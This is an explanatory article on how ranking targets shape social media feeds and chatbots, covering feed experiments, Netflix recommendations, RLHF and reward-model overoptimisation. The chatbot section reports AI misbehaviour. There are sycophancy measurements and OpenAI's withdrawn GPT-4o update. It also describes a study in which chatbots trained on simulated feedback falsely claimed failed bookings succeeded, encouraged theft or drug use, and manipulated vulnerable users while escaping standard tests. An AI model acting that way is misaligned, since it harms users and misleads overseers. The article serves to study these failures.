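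The experiment took place in the summer of 2024. After three days with their normal feeds, 1,256 people began a week in which some saw far fewer hostile posts, some saw more, and others continued as before. The day after it ended, they rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer:

| | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth towards the other party | Range consistent with the data |
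|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both ranges nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. Still, the two groups moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, and answers to short surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants noticed no change to their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

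Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on engagement and suggest that platforms could show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. That suggestion is less certain. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group. The difference could be due to chance in such a small experiment, but if it were real, the rate of likes would have fallen by about 16 per cent, which a platform would certainly notice.

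Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users in the United States. They analysed 9,386 people, each of whom had been assigned at random to an unchanged feed or one of five alternatives:

- one that promoted compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts
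- one that did the same and also demoted insults and outrage
- one that replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties
- one that replaced political posts with posts likely to appeal to supporters of both
- one that added news from credible outlets.

Across the five alternatives, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. A broader measure of affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

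The experiment suggests that a feed can become slightly less divisive without driving people away, but participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it missed what people saw on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, because that would also change what people post.

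### How all these results can be true

The experiments differ in what they changed, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
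| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X moved down or added | 1 week | Down or up by about 2 points |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts or news promoted on three platforms | 6 months | Down by about 1.5 points |

The Facebook experiment greatly changed whose posts people saw, but those posts were almost as hostile as before. Uncivil content fell from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of the feed, a drop of about one item a day. In the experiment on hostile posts, people normally saw about 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile, and the change removed about 15 of the hostile ones. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the difference in scale is large. If hostile posts make people dislike the other party, we would expect the second change to have more effect than the first.

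X's own algorithm changes the feed in a less targeted way than the reranking did. It promotes entertainment as well as political activists, and it can make a feed angrier on average while changing the number of very hostile posts by far less than 91 per cent. An audit can therefore find that the ranked feed is angrier, while an experiment that switches it on finds no change in polarisation. The ranked feed did shift opinions on current events, which may be easier to change than long-held feelings about a party.

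The lasting effect of followed accounts may explain why the 2020 experiments, and the part of the X experiment that switched the ranked feed off, found no change in attitudes. Most of these users had spent years with a ranked feed, and it had probably already influenced whom they followed. Switching it off for a few weeks or months therefore doesn't show what would have happened if they had never had one.

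Small effects are also easy to miss or exaggerate. The Facebook researchers could not rule out effects as large as 0.12 standard deviations for every outcome, so they could have missed an effect of 0.03 on some of them. But imprecision can't be the whole explanation, because they could have detected an effect of about 0.02 on affective polarisation.

Like tests with holdout groups, all these experiments miss effects that reach everyone, because they changed only the participants' feeds. Suppose hostile posts make up 14 per cent of a ranked feed and 10 per cent of a chronological one, but would make up only 6 per cent if nobody's feed were ranked, because authors write some of them for the reward that ranking gives. An experiment that switches individual users to a chronological feed would measure a difference of 4 percentage points, while the full effect of ranking would be 8. A small experimental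 result is therefore compatible with a larger effect on society, but it isn't evidence for one.

### What personalised recommendation adds

Ranked feeds also help people find things they like. In the audit of Twitter, readers felt slightly happier with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one and wanted its tweets slightly more, when political and other tweets were counted together. A chronological feed is also biased, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

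The most detailed estimate of the benefit comes from *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, in which Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) studied the choices of two million American Netflix subscribers among about 7,000 films and shows. Their statistical model separates how much a subscriber already wants to watch a title from the added effect of recommending it. They used it to estimate how engagement would change if Netflix replaced its recommendation system with a simpler one.

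| Replacement | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| An older method of personalisation that Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Titles chosen at random | −16% |

Recommending popular titles to everyone would avoid only a quarter of the loss from random choice, while the older personalised method would avoid three-quarters. According to the model, both would also make viewing less varied than it is now.

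The model also shows that recommendations don't cause all the viewing that follows them. People who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average subscriber who isn't. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3 per cent of this difference to selection, meaning the system picked people who were already more likely to watch. Another 6.8 per cent is the effect the recommendation would have on anyone. The remaining 41.9 per cent comes from targeting, or choosing people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect.

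To see what this means, suppose an average subscriber has a 0.1 per cent chance of watching a certain film on a given day. The researchers estimate that recommending a title to an average subscriber triples this chance, which here adds 0.2 percentage points. If that is 6.8 per cent of the difference, the rest follows:

| Part of the difference | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Selection | 1.5 |
| Effect on anyone | 0.2 |
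| Targeting | 1.2 |

The recommendation itself adds 1.4 points for the people who receive it, seven times what it would add for an average subscriber. Selection refers to the choices these people would have made without the recommendation. Titles with a sizeable but specific audience gained more from targeting than widely popular or very obscure ones.

These are estimates from a model, not results from subscribers who lost their recommendations. The researchers checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly recommended more or less of certain kinds of title. Its predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what happened. The experiment is a good test of how the model handles substitution between titles, but a weaker test of the 4, 12 and 16 per cent figures, which involve much larger changes. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and had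 a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

The estimates also measure viewing, not benefit to viewers. Zielnicki and colleagues treat viewing as a strong proxy for the recommendations' value to the company, because it correlates with whether subscribers stay, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to users. More viewing is probably a sign of a better choice when someone is picking a film for the evening, but it is less reliable in a feed of short posts, where people don't have to decide whether to see the next one.

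### What is known, what is disputed and what outsiders can't measure

The best-supported finding is that ranking feeds by predicted engagement increases use. Netflix's estimates, the experiments on X and Meta's platforms, and Twitter's internal tests all support this. There is also good evidence that Twitter's ranking in early 2023 favoured angry and partisan tweets, and that users didn't want more of the political tweets it chose. That evidence comes from American users of one platform with an unusual amount of politics, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of feed, such as cooking videos.

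Researchers still disagree about how much ranked feeds have changed people's attitudes. The X experiment found an effect on opinions that the Meta experiments did not, and no other team has yet repeated its test of switching an algorithm on. The attempts to reduce polarisation had small effects, and nobody knows how long they would last after the feed returned to normal. The role of replies on X is still a hypothesis.

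Some of these disputes will be hard for outsiders to settle. A browser extension can record the posts that reach the browser, but not the thousands of candidates that the system rejected or the probabilities it gave them. X has published its weights, but the score also depends on predictions that only X can see. Outsiders also rarely see what people view in mobile apps, and a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

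A platform running its own tests would also struggle to measure how ranking affects what people write. X has replaced its ranking model since the audits of 2023 and 2024, so researchers would have to repeat those audits to learn whether the results still hold.

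## Human approval as the target: chatbots trained on user ratings

A chatbot writes its own answers rather than ranking existing posts as a feed does, but its developers also have to choose a target. They may want answers that are true and useful to the person asking. Whether someone liked an answer is much easier to record, so developers train chatbots partly to produce answers that people approve of.

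### How ratings train a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is not the same as being helpful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The work had three steps:

1. Contractors, from a team of 40, wrote good answers to prompts (requests to the model), and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This training set had about 13,000 prompts.
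2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer.
3. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula turns the scores of two answers into a prediction:

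chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to reduce log loss, with a label of 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so a model can predict it in the same way as a click.

The method worked well for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. At this stage, training for approval also made the answers more truthful. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a standard test, and when it had to work from a supplied text, it made things up in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

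### What approval leaves out

Raters can reward the truth only if they recognise it. Suppose a tenant asks for help with a letter that rests on a mistake about the law. Answer A corrects the mistake and answer B goes along with it. In this invented example, 30 per cent of raters notice the mistake, and 90 per cent of those prefer A. Of the other 70 per cent, only 30 per cent prefer A. The share who prefer A is

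0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 48 per cent

A perfectly accurate reward model would therefore score B slightly higher, by 0.08. If 40 per cent of raters noticed the mistake, 54 per cent would prefer A and the model would score A higher.

Training can turn this small difference into a large one. Developers often subtract a penalty to stop the chatbot from moving too far from the model they started with:

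objective = average predicted reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if both models give every answer the same probability and larger the more their probabilities differ. The objective is highest when the odds of B against A equal their original odds multiplied by e^(difference in score ÷ β). If the starting model gave each answer half the time, a 52 to 48 split among raters would raise B's share to 69 per cent with a β of 0.1. With a β of 0.02, B's share would rise to 98 per cent, and the chatbot would almost always repeat the tenant's mistake.

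Approval also comes too early to reflect long-term benefit, since people usually rate an answer before acting on it. It also leaves out the views of other people the answer affects, such as the sister of a user who asks whether it was right to shout at her.

The choice of raters also matters. Ouyang and colleagues say their method fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, but both groups were doing the same job.

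### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The company's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the update was "overly flattering or agreeable", behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

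OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the result, as they do in a feed's ranking score. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

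Some invented scores show how this could happen:

| | Main signal | Predicted thumbs-up | Total if thumbs-up has a weight of 0.5 | Total if it has a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The main signal favours the candid answer in both cases, but the flattering one wins once the weight on thumbs-up exceeds two-thirds.

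Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

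The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better.

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

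The company then said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to testers' judgement
- let some users try new models early
- revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

It did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Its diagnosis was also an early assessment, and neither post reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. It is therefore uncertain how much the signal contributed to the problem.

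Neither post mentions advertising revenue or time spent as a training signal. But usage counts in OpenAI's A/B tests, so engagement can influence which models it releases even if it plays no direct part in training. Outsiders can't check how strong this influence is because OpenAI, unlike X, which has published the weights for its feed, has not published the weights of its reward signals.

### Over-optimising a reward model

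Three years earlier, OpenAI researchers had measured the effects of optimising too hard against a reward model. Asking people to rate answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The researchers used it to label 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth of these for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

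They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is not the penalty in the earlier formula. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the distance follows from the number of answers, since the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score changes as follows:

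| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it after seeing all the results.

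Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising this distance worked like stopping the training early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

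"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, because the proxy has to score answers that are less and less like those it was trained on. Developers can correct some of this by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. If they do this in k equal stages, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the final gold score will be β × d × log k higher, assuming that α and β stay the same.

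The experiment treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so it does not measure the gap between what raters choose and what is good for them. In the tenant's case, a gold model trained on the same raters' choices would also score the wrong answer higher.

Later studies found similar limits with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes that performance grows roughly in proportion to

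√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no gain and developers need more data. But data help slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41 per cent.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the ratings come from users whose approval can be gained through harmful behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation positive or negative, and the team repeatedly retrained the chatbot on these ratings.

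Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft and who rewarded encouragement. In another task, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. The retrained chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.

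In the therapy task, the team then made only 2 per cent of users vulnerable, by describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and having them reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to behave badly with those users and normally with almost everyone else. An invented example shows why approval training favours this:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
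|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Targeting produces the highest average. A developer who looked only at that average would see a gain of about one percentage point and no sign of harm.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Adding safety examples to each round of training had little effect, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it replaced false confirmations with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and chatbots given extra safety examples sometimes scored better than the original.

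The researchers designed these tasks to give harmful answers an advantage, and no real person took part, so the results don't measure how often this happens in commercial training. But they show that safety training may not withstand later training on ratings, and that a small group of users can be enough to teach a chatbot harmful behaviour.

### Measurements of flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the chatbots did so 49 per cent more often than people did. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

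These rates are based only on answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For general requests for advice, that was typically about 885 of 3,027 answers.

In the best-known result, chatbots sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although readers had decided that every writer was in the wrong. The chatbots could answer only "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong" in this test (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper), so a coin toss would also have sided with about half the writers. The result shows that the chatbots often missed a clear consensus, but it is weaker evidence of a bias towards the user than the comparison with people's advice is.

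The tests ran from March to August 2025. More recent chatbots do well on simple tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried short prompts, such as questions with a false premise, on four models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-nano. It found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompt type and method, which it takes to mean that the tests had become too easy. On ten of the Reddit posts, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's framing half the time under ordinary step-by-step prompting, though ten posts are too few for a reliable rate.

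Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran larger tests on GPT-5.4-mini. They compared its ordinary behaviour with its behaviour when instructed to put accuracy first or to flatter the user. The first column of results comes from survey questions on which the user had stated a view, and the second from factual questions on which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong or alternative answer.

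| Version | Agreed with the user's view | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to flatter strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% |

An instruction alone raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points, so without it the model often abandoned correct answers it could have kept. Most of this evidence comes from small models and models available by mid-2025, and the largest current models may behave differently.

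### Effects on users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. These are the differences between people who received support and people who received criticism:

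| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first study | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, second study | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict | +25% | −10% |

People still rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and after discussing a real conflict they were 13 per cent more willing to use the supportive chatbot again. In the second study, some participants thought a person had written the reply and others thought an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

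The experiments compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral condition. In the real-conflict study, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves. Nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts. The supportive chatbot was realistic, as it endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do. The study measured what people intended just after the conversation, not whether they later apologised.

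Naveed and Fain help to fill this gap by including a chatbot with no special instructions. In their first study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day week, and in the second, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary version. Users may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra praise. If so, a developer could make a very flattering chatbot somewhat less flattering without losing approval, but would lose some by making an ordinary one franker.

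The version people talked to did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or the quality of their final emails, which another language model graded. Each study had about 50 people per version, so moderate effects could have gone undetected. The results may also differ from Cheng and colleagues' because people have more at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a debate about plastic bags.

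### How far the comparison with click ranking holds

In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot generates n answers, a reward model scores them and the user sees the top one, much as a feed scores and selects posts. At worst, a bad proxy picks the worst of the n answers. By the formula above, choosing from 500 candidates produces a KL divergence of about 5.2 from the distribution of answers without selection. Reaching 20 would take about 1.3 billion candidates.

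Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because it changes how the chatbot writes. Each round starts from the answers favoured in the last round, so training can reach answers the original model would almost never have produced. In the 2022 experiments, though, reinforcement learning needed a much larger distance for the same gain, so the distances for the two methods aren't directly comparable.

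Feeds also depend on publishers to adapt to the target. When a site ranks by clicks, writers may take months to learn which headlines work, and some refuse to write them. A chatbot's training process both finds what raises the score and produces it, with no writer who might object. A chatbot can also write a reply to a gullible user's exact words, whereas a feed can show that user only posts that someone has already written. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit this way, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

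Chatbot developers have an easier task in one respect, because they can reward correctness directly when a computer can check the response. The computer can run a program that the chatbot has written, for example, or compare the chatbot's answer to a sum with the right one. Advice about a quarrel cannot be checked this way. Developers can easily collect users' approval of it, but nobody records whether the advice was good.

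## Changing the objective: surveys, stated values, user controls and legal duties

If a chatbot developer has no record of whether advice was good, they could ask the user a week later how things turned out. Social media companies already ask some users about individual posts and rank partly by the answers. Designers can also favour posts that people approve of across political divides, let users choose which values their feeds promote, or give them settings and buttons to control what they see. Some governments now require platforms to offer an alternative to personalised ranking, or restrict personalised feeds for children.

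### Surveys as a ranking signal

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company added survey answers to the ranking of Reels, its short videos:

1. The app picks viewing sessions at random and asks how well a video matches the user's interests, on a scale of 1 to 5.
2. Engineers weight the answers to correct for differences in who replies, and convert each answer to yes or no.
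3. A small model learns to predict the answer, mainly from the main ranking model's existing predictions.
4. The ranking formula gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted chance of a yes, and lowers those with a low chance.

The app needs a model because answers are scarce. Suppose it asks about one viewing in 10,000 and 5 per cent of people reply. A hundred million viewings would produce only 500 answers, and most videos would have none. The small model has an easier task than the main one because it only has to learn how existing predictions relate to the answers. It might learn that a long viewing is a good sign if the user is also likely to share the video.

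The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. Suppose heavy users account for half of all viewings and answer 4 per cent of questions, while occasional users account for the other half and answer 1 per cent. If videos match heavy users' interests 70 per cent of the time and occasional users' 40 per cent of the time, the true average is 55 per cent, but the raw answers give

(0.04 × 70 + 0.01 × 40) ÷ (0.04 + 0.01) = 64 per cent

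Counting each occasional user's answer four times brings the figure back to 55. This is inverse propensity weighting again, with the chance of answering in place of the chance of seeing an item. It can't correct for differences the platform doesn't record. If bored users close the app instead of answering, the weighted average will still be too high.

Facebook had previously used simple rules to infer users' interests. When those rules classed a video as a match, users agreed 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for the new model. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent, and Meta says retention also improved. The model was built to predict the ratings, so their rise is unsurprising, and the engagement and retention results are better evidence. Meta reports no margins of error.

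Many models that predict survey answers are much less accurate than engineers would like. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 specialists, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. One said that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the best-scoring of 1,000 items would still be 0.2 × 3.24 = 0.65 standard deviations better than average. Surveys may be less common at other companies, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls their use in ranking "far from pervasive".

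### Which question to ask

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. Participants in the workshop had often found that asking whether a post makes you angry gets very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that people who liked a video still have to say how much.

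In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and six colleagues, all at Meta, compared three questions about recommended videos. They collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries, then tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back to watch videos the next day.

| Information used in the prediction | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other user and video data | 78.0% | 0.830 |
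| The same, plus "How likely are you to return for more posts like this?" | 83.0% | 0.860 |
| The same, plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% | 0.828 |
| The same, plus "Does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% | 0.838 |

(The table shortens the questions.) Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It made a bigger difference for people who had used the platform little, raising the AUC from 0.63 to 0.70, because the platform had less data on their behaviour.

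These results are a poor guide to which question a feed should use. Someone who is tired of the app may answer "unlikely" whatever video they see, so the answer could predict that they will stay away even if the video isn't the reason. The question about interests barely improved the predictions, yet ranking by it raised retention in Meta's test of Reels. As with clicks and retention, differences between users need not match the effect of changing the ranking.

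Bakhshi and colleagues therefore ran an A/B test too. They trained a model to predict whether a user would say they were likely to return, and adjusted each video's ranking score according to the predicted chance p:

p above 0.76: add α

p below 0.38: subtract β × (0.38 − p)

otherwise: no change

If α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, a video with a p of 0.8 gains 0.05, one with a p of 0.18 loses 0.10, and one with a p of 0.5 keeps its score. The researchers chose the upper cut-off so that 80 per cent of predictions above it were right. For the lower cut-off, 60 per cent of predictions below it were right, so about two in five demotions would be mistakes, not counting users with neutral opinions.

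Over 14 days, the number of sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large. Reported content fell by 1.36 per cent and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6 per cent. Some of this fall may not be due to the survey, because the model also used signs of negative feedback as features.

### Effects on retention and satisfaction

In 2024, several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, though others were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this link. Meta's two tests now provide some, but Meta was testing its own changes, and the only retention figure it reported is tiny.

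Neither test shows that people were more satisfied with their lives or even with Facebook as a whole. Platforms find such effects hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically alter well-being, polarisation and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A test would need about 3,200 answers per group for an effect of 0.05 to be twice its standard error, and about 80,000 for an effect of 0.01.

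Adding a term to the ranking formula also leaves the company's other goals unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "platforms maximise X" can refer to the formula, the rule for launching changes, a team's annual targets or the whole company's goals. Meta added survey predictions to its formula but still judged the results partly by engagement and retention. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms value engagement mainly because it helps retain users. If so, they have a reason to replace clicks with survey answers when this brings people back, but not when people say they would like to use the app less.

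### Quality scores

Platforms can also rank by quality scores, which are the same for every viewer. Google pays people to assess search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Workshop participants generally believed that many such scores improve long-term retention, as the tests of clickbait and tabloid-style videos described earlier suggest. But the company must decide what counts as quality, and engagement may fall at first.

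A simpler fix is to change the weights for sensitive topics. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently. This approach doesn't require surveys, but it does require a reliable way to identify such posts.

### Letting users weight values

A platform could ask people what they want their feeds to promote, rather than asking about individual posts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), using the same 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used to study X. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user weights each value from −1 to 1, and the system adds up the post's weighted scores.

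Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and wealth −1. One post describes a friend's charity run, and another boasts about a bonus:

charity run: 1 × 5 (caring) + 0.5 × 2 (achievement) = 6

bonus: 0.5 × 4 (achievement) − 1 × 5 (wealth) = −3

The labels were reasonably accurate. On 4,562 posts, the model's scores differed from the mean human rating by an average of 0.95 points, while a single person's ratings differed from those of the other raters by 1.07. A platform would need to label each post only once, because the labels don't depend on who is reading.

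In two experiments, American users of X saw two unlabelled versions of their own feeds side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by values. They had to say which was which.

| Experiment | How the value-based feed was set up | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 141 people | One of the person's most important values, from a questionnaire | 76.1% |
| 250 people | One value that the person chose on a slider | 72.6% |
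| 250 people | Several values that the person chose on sliders | 61.5% |

Guessing would be right in 50 per cent of trials. If people either recognised the feed or guessed, they recognised it in about 52, 45 and 23 per cent of trials. Most of the fall came between one value and several, and moving more sliders than that made little difference.

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order was almost unrelated to X's (average rank correlation 0.06). Their settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their answers to the values questionnaire. So people can change their feeds a great deal with the sliders, even if they often can't tell whether the result matches their choices. Each person took part in a single session, and the main measure was whether they recognised the feed, so it is not known whether they would enjoy it or keep using it.

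In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as usual. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but had not engaged more with such posts while scrolling.

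In interviews, 20 of these people each designed a news feed for one of three fictional users. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by the posts' total engagement, and had a similar mix of political views. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy theory post and then seeing many similar ones.

Kim and colleagues excluded people whose choices and behaviour agreed, so the study can't show how common the gap is. They also supplied a politically mixed set of only 15 posts. People choosing from a larger set might have left out more opposing views.

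### Approval across political divides

A feed can also favour posts that people on different sides approve of, a method known as bridging-based ranking. One simple version scores a post by its approval rate on whichever side likes it less. Here are three invented posts:

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the right | 90% | 20% | 55% | 20% |
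| Explanation of a town's budget | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Accurate report of a scandal on the right | 85% | 15% | 50% | 15% |

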